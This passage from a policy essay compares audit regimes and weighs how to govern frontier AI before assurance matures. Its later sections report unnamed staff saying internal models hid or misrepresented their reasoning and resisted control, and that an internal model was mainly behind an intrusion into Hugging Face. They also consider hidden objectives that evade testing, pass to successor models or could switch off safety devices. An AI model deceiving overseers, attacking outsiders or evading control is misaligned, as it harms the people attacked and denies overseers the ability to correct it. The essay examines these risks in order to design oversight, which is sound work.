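The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to set up ways to look for violations when no one had complained. Timko and Schmidt say the law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues had thought it did not. If the comptroller is right, the weak enforcement was at least partly the city's choice.

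That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities. Better enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but the audits would still have no pass mark unless the city council added one.

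The law did create paying customers for a new kind of auditor, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But the law had a flaw that frontier AI laws should avoid. It placed the legal duty on employers, most of whom rent their tools from software vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor could usually see the training data or the tools' inner workings.

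### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has met a long list of duties. These range from simple ones, such as giving users a way to report illegal content, to broad ones, such as assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks" to elections, children and public health. The first 19 services came under these rules in 2023, and most of their first audit reports appeared in late November 2024.

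Finding auditors was not the main difficulty. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google and Meta and KPMG auditing TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm. Many auditors used ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, so they knew how to plan the work and word a conclusion.

ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, but hardly any existed for the broad duties. An auditor could establish that a platform had a button for reporting illegal posts, but it was much harder to judge whether the platform had identified the right risks to children or reduced them enough, because nobody had defined "enough". Auditors often worked from the platform's own interpretation of such terms. The reports therefore tend to be more informative about whether a platform had a process for assessing risks than about whether its recommendations were harming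 teenagers.

Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, since the Commission might later contradict them, but it left readers without conclusions on some of the questions they cared about most.

The first reports had some value. Auditors gave negative opinions on several duties, and platforms must say publicly what they will do about any recommendations they receive. The Commission can also investigate on its own and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking the act's rules on transparency and misleading design.

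The quality of these audits now matters for AI regulation too. When an AI system is part of one of these platforms, the European Union's new regulation makes the platform's existing risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking the AI. The EU's AI Office can still run its own investigation, and it may often need to if the audits stay as they are.

### Why some duties worked better than others

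| Case | Assessors when the duty began | What was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts | An established profession | Some basic methods; outside inspection | Audits became normal quickly, but major frauds exposed the gaps |
| EU medical devices | About 20 approved bodies, down from more than 50 | Capacity | Deadlines moved by up to four and a half years; the number of bodies later grew |
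| EU high-risk AI | Few with approval | Standards and national authorities | Duties postponed by 12 to 16 months before they began |
| New York hiring tools | A small, new industry | A pass mark, a clear scope and active enforcement | Few published audits, most of them favourable |
| EU online platforms | Accounting and consulting firms | Criteria for the broad duties | Reports on time, but strongest on process |

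A legal duty seems to create assessors. The number of notified bodies for medical devices more than doubled in about four years, and accounting firms moved into platform audits in little more than a year. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that he expects legal and other risks to start creating demand for AI assurance soon. But attracting firms is easier than giving them good methods. Brundage and colleagues want the number of frontier auditors to grow quickly, and also worry that the audits could become a "checkbox exercise". New York shows how that could happen even with few auditors.

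The EU had delays while New York had thin reports, largely because only the EU blocked products that lacked an assessor's approval. A European manufacturer couldn't sell a new pacemaker without a certificate, so a shortage of assessors threatened patients' treatment, and the EU extended the deadline. In New York, an employer could keep using a tool even if the auditor found it biased. A poor audit didn't stop an employer from using a tool either, so there was little pressure to improve the audits.

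A law on frontier AI could fail in either way. If developers needed an auditor's approval before every release and only three teams could give it, businesses waiting for the next model would soon press the government to postpone the rule. If developers only had to publish some kind of audit, they could meet the deadline with reports from which the public learned very little.

A law also works better if companies can't decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted is better than New York's law in this respect. It covers developers above set levels of computing power and revenue, so a developer could not escape an audit by describing its decision-making differently.

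If a law creates auditors but puts off creating an inspector to oversee them, the public may rely on poor audits for a long time. American accounting had no such inspector for almost 70 years, and the weaknesses in New York's reviews became known only when the comptroller repeated the reviews.

The five cases are evidence against the view that assurance must be mature before the law requires it. Assurance was not fully mature at the start in any of them, and in most it improved once it was required. The cases can't settle how much the laws caused, because nobody knows how many bias auditors New York would have had without Local Law 144, and American companies were already buying audits before 1933. They also don't support trusting the results from the first day, since investors in McKesson & Robbins had certified accounts that were false.

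### Where the comparison is weaker

Accountants started visiting warehouses because a company had lied about what was in them. Investors lost money, but the economy recovered, and auditors had decades to apply the lesson. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, there might be no comparable recovery. Even if Ball is right that people can't learn everything about safety in advance, a profession that improves mainly after disasters is a poor model for checking systems whose first disaster could be that large.

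A grace period is also more dangerous when the worst failure is irreversible. The EU could extend old certificates for medical devices because doctors had used most of the devices for years and regulators could withdraw any that proved harmful. A frontier model released last month has no such track record, and nobody can withdraw it if the company has published its weights.

Frontier AI also changes much faster than the subjects of most of these audits. A method for counting stock in 1939 still worked in 1949. The Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first duties that depend on them will begin in December 2027. A frontier developer with a major release every 110 days would release about 15 models in that time, and a standard written for the first might not cover the main danger in the fifteenth. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion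 may become misleading within days or weeks.

In its second article, Accounting Today dismisses the claim that AI moves too fast to audit. A bank's auditor checks whether the controls over the bank's transactions work, rather than examining each of the millions of transactions. Accounting Today argues that an auditor of an AI company could likewise examine how it trains and evaluates its models without examining every answer they give.

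This reply is good for claims about how a company behaves. A rule to test every model before internal use can stay the same while the models change, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it. The reply is weaker for claims about what a model can do. A bank's auditor knows what a correct transaction looks like, and can test the bank's controls by seeing whether they catch incorrect ones. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to tell whether an AI company's controls have missed a hidden objective in a frontier model.

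## What to do while assurance is immature

Governments and developers have to decide what to do with each new frontier model before anyone has a dependable way to find a hidden objective in it. Proposals as of December 2026 range from delaying the models to regulating only how people use them.

### Holding back

The most cautious rule forbids building or releasing a system that nobody can assure. If good assurance methods take longer to develop than hoped, the system stays unbuilt or unreleased, and the public is not exposed to it.

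Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence would apply this rule without a time limit, but Anthropic's chief executive would not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants developers to slow down, and on 30 November he outlined a law that would require them to.

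Parekh (2026) describes the outline in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. The outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. In a second post, Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they slow companies down and also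 reward them for making models safer.

If a developer makes a major release about every 110 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 55% to 82% of the time between releases. That wait is long enough for many AAL-1 audits, but probably not for most AAL-2 audits. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, or 13% of the interval, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

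Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the company could wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has paused the general release of new advanced models too, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

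The main objection to holding back is that rivals may press ahead. Amodei estimates that American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. If one company alone held back for a year, another would probably build an equally dangerous model, perhaps with less care.

Amodei proposes binding every American developer by law, seeking cooperation with China on safety and keeping tight controls on chip exports. If this worked, it would provide months rather than years of extra time. That would help with problems that more staff can fix, such as weak protection against theft, but it may not help much with finding hidden objectives, because researchers don't know how long that work will take.

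Amodei also has to persuade people that he means it. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim thought it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably a step backwards, because it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. The November outline would require much more. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was received coldly outside Anthropic, although *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

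### Government approval before release

Requiring government approval takes the decision away from the company that stands to profit. It also protects careful developers from careless competitors, because all of them need the same permission.

The United States has moved towards this, although the executive order it used appears to rule it out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with any model that crosses a secret threshold for cyberattack ability. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order calls the arrangement voluntary and says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing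 or "preclearance".

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the government was licensing models anyway. His evidence was its withdrawal of Fable and its request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. The public record doesn't make clear when either restriction ended or what the developers had to show first. The practice seems to have outlasted both cases, since *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said in December that a bill requiring approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Secret decisions are a poor substitute for a standard, because other developers can't learn from them what they need to do.

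Delay is also expensive. Ball points out that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasted six months, a 30-day hold would use up a sixth of it, and the 90-day hold in the earlier draft would have used up half. He also warns that companies are building data centres assuming they can sell worldwide, so tight limits on customers could damage the wider economy.

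Congress could replace this informal system with a public one. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan; Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined |
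| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Two Democrats and one Republican |

Schiff had argued in September that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. It would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set amount of human oversight, so the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI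 research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for a developer to make about five major releases. That delay is a serious weakness, but without it, the regulator might have to approve models before it has any standards. The Institute for Security and Technology found the opposite problem in OpenAI's proposal for federal testing. A company could release its model if the government missed a deadline, so the testing requirement would bind developers only as far as testers could keep up. Under a strict approval system, a shortage of testers would delay every model, including the safe ones.

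As a partial answer, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, almost as soon as the law passed, to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These orders require evidence that a model is dangerous, rather than the evidence of safety that a licence requires. Tests are much better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, so emergency orders are the part of an approval system that immature assurance can best support, though they would not stop models whose dangers nobody had found.

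None of these bills is law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He thinks a light-touch law is wiser and more likely to pass.

### Disclosure now, with checking built alongside

Another approach is to leave most decisions with companies for now, make them disclose what they are doing, and build up independent checking. The FRONTIER Act began as a bill of this kind. The version Obernolte introduced in July included model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and its duties varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

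Disclosure can start soonest because it depends least on things that don't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology calls it the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's proposal, since Congress could adapt companies' existing reports and the formats in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. By contrast, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement.

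Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that legally requiring verification would create a market for it. Engineers could then build careers outside the AI companies, and insurers could base their prices on independent findings. They also argue that the public learned about the summer's intrusions only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The claim is fair for the Anthropic intrusions that the victims had not noticed. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the bill.

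Critics object that a company can disclose a lax safety framework, follow it and pass its audit. In September, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, which they said the government should set. The letter also asked for mandatory independent audits.

Supporters can reply that officials need a few years of disclosures and audits before they can write good standards. That is reasonable for risks that develop slowly enough for officials to learn from them. Congress could also make the disclosures more useful with little extra effort. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that an audit against a company's own framework doesn't reveal whether the public report left something out. It suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone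 be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

### Rules against particular kinds of misuse

Stout would avoid general oversight of AI systems. He thinks the danger usually lies in who can use a particular capability and for what, rather than in the existence of a model. He wants clear, enforceable rules against specific kinds of misuse and would otherwise leave companies free to operate. He also thinks the best defence against harmful AI is more AI, because people can use the same abilities to find attacks and respond to them. A small group of licensed assessors could slow the spread of those defences.

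Parts of the June executive order follow this approach. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Neither measure requires anyone to certify that a model is safe, so both could work while assurance is immature.

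A model may cause harm that no person intended. Nobody at OpenAI told its models to attack Hugging Face, and a law against using AI to hack is hard to apply in such a case. Punishment also comes too late to prevent a pandemic, and defence may be slower than attack. A software company can sometimes distribute a fix within hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

Stout's approach can be extended to some of this. Ball recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon whichever model the attacker used. A liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act would give developers a reason to prevent their models from attacking outsiders. These measures would make society less dependent on assurance about each model, but they wouldn't help anyone determine whether a developer can control its models.

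### Staged trust

The last approach is to permit only the uses that present evidence supports, and allow more as the evidence improves. Suppose an electricity company is considering one model for three jobs. In each job, the model has completed 3,000 realistic trials without a serious failure, so by the 3/n rule its rate of serious failure is probably no higher than 0.1%. Using the model would save the company $1 million a year in each job.

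| Use | Times a year | Cost of one failure | Highest likely loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting fault reports that engineers check | 50,000 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Installing changes to the billing software | 2,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Operating switches on the grid without human approval | 10,000 | $20 million | $200 million |

The company can reasonably let the model do the first two jobs. It should refuse the third, even though the model has the same test record, because the possible loss is 200 times the saving. To bring that loss below $1 million, the company would need to show that the model fails less than once in 200,000 operations, which would take 600,000 trials without a failure. If the model recommended each operation and a person made the decision, collecting that many trials would take 60 years at 10,000 a year. Realistic simulations would be faster, but somebody would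 have to show that they resembled the grid.

The company might do better to reduce the harm. If a simple cut-out device limited each failure to one street and $20,000 of damage, the highest likely loss would fall to $200,000, and the company could allow the third use with the evidence it already had. It would then need good evidence about the device, which engineers know how to test. This calculation covers only ordinary mistakes. A model with a hidden objective might behave well in every trial and then cause many failures at once, so the model should also be unable to switch off the device.

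Both leading American developers have moved towards trusting models in stages. Anthropic's present rules allow a new model to do safety work immediately and capability research after 14 days, but delay general release until filters against misuse are better. OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on AI capability, raised only as companies prove their safeguards. But Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no government role or means of enforcement, so the companies would decide for themselves when the evidence was good enough.

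Stages also tend to widen more easily than they narrow. Customers come to rely on each new permission, while the model behind it keeps changing. AISI's outdated policy on internet access is an example. A sound scheme would therefore make each permission expire when the model changes significantly, unless someone showed that the old evidence still applied. It would also state in advance which incidents would move a model back a stage, and give that decision to someone outside the company. Major releases every few months could mean a lot of repeated testing, but it would be concentrated on the riskiest uses.

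### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use is a problem for all five approaches because a developer can run a model for months without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Because these sources are unnamed, readers can't tell how widely staff share their fears.

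Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some people wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face intrusion supports this, since it came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. Internal models can also be very valuable, so a company that can't release one will still want to use it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

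A policy of holding back therefore has to cover training and internal use as well as release. If it covers only release, companies may keep their most dangerous models to themselves, where fewer outsiders can study them. Amodei's outline meets this requirement because the government could block a training run. Anthropic's own 14-day wait partly meets it, but Anthropic decides when the wait starts and whether staff have followed the rule.

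The June order covers the period before outside partners receive a model, and the MONITOR Act requires approval before release. A developer that never planned to release a model might not need permission under either. The SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment. But a model can do damage during training or testing, so the environment meant to contain it should be checked first.

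Disclosure rules can cover internal models if companies have to report on them. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill. Ball goes further and would regulate the company rather than each model. He argues that a developer may have many models, and that in future their weights could change daily or differ for each user. An auditor who examined how the company controls its internal research would not have to start again each time a model changed. But without an independent record of the company's computing, the auditor would still depend on the company to reveal what it was running.

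Stout's approach helps least here. Customer identity checks don't apply to a model without customers, and staff who use it for research aren't misusing it. Liability would still apply if the model harmed an outsider who could trace the attack.

Under staged trust, each internal use of a model would need its own permission. A developer might let a model solve mathematical problems on an isolated machine but not write the training code for its successor. The second use has higher stakes, because a model with a hidden objective could pass that objective on to later models, and staff might not notice for several generations. The developer also gains the most from that use, which is a good reason for someone else to decide when it can start.

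### If assurance matures slowly, or never does

Each approach is a bet on how fast assurance will improve, and the bets fail in different ways.

| Approach | Cost if assurance matures slowly | Cost if some claims can never be assured |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Years of lost benefits; rivals may catch up | The delay becomes a permanent ban |
| Government approval | Backlogs, or approvals based on weak evidence | Officials must refuse for ever or openly accept an unknown risk |
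| Disclosure first | Dangerous models may come into use before anyone can check them properly | The public learns what companies believe, but not whether it is true |
| Rules on misuse | Little extra cost for crimes by people | Models that act on their own remain largely uncovered |
| Staged trust | High-stakes uses stay closed while others go ahead | Some uses stay closed unless engineers can limit the harm |

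Longer waits are harder to justify. In the earlier example, the possible harm had to exceed 125 times the system's yearly benefits to justify a one-year wait, and it would have to exceed 625 times those benefits to justify a five-year wait. Even five years could be reasonable for a system that might kill a large part of humanity. But the calculation assumes that nobody else builds the system during that time, and with China six to twelve months behind, that would require an international agreement.

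Disclosure has the opposite weakness. It imposes little burden while nothing goes wrong, but if something does, the victims bear most of the harm. That may be acceptable when courts can compensate them and companies can correct their mistakes. But disclosure is a poor basis for accepting a risk of irreversible catastrophe, because the reports would be most informative after the event.

CDT observes that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system. This complicates staged trust, which depends on sorting uses by their stakes in advance. A customer could turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one by connecting a model approved for drafting reports to software that acts on those reports automatically. The permission would therefore have to cover the model's tools and connections as well as its stated purpose.

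Staged trust still seems to sacrifice the fewest benefits if assurance is slow, because an electricity company can keep using AI to draft reports while engineers work out how to assure an automated grid. It also works well with parts of the other approaches. Disclosure can supply some of the evidence, an emergency power can close a stage that opened too soon, and rules on misuse can reduce the harm any model can do.

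If nobody finds a way to rule out hidden objectives, staged trust and holding back would treat the most dangerous uses the same way. A government could keep prohibiting those uses or decide that the benefits justify a risk no assessor can measure. If it allowed them, it should say plainly that it had accepted an unmeasured risk, rather than let people infer from an auditor's certificate that someone had measured it.
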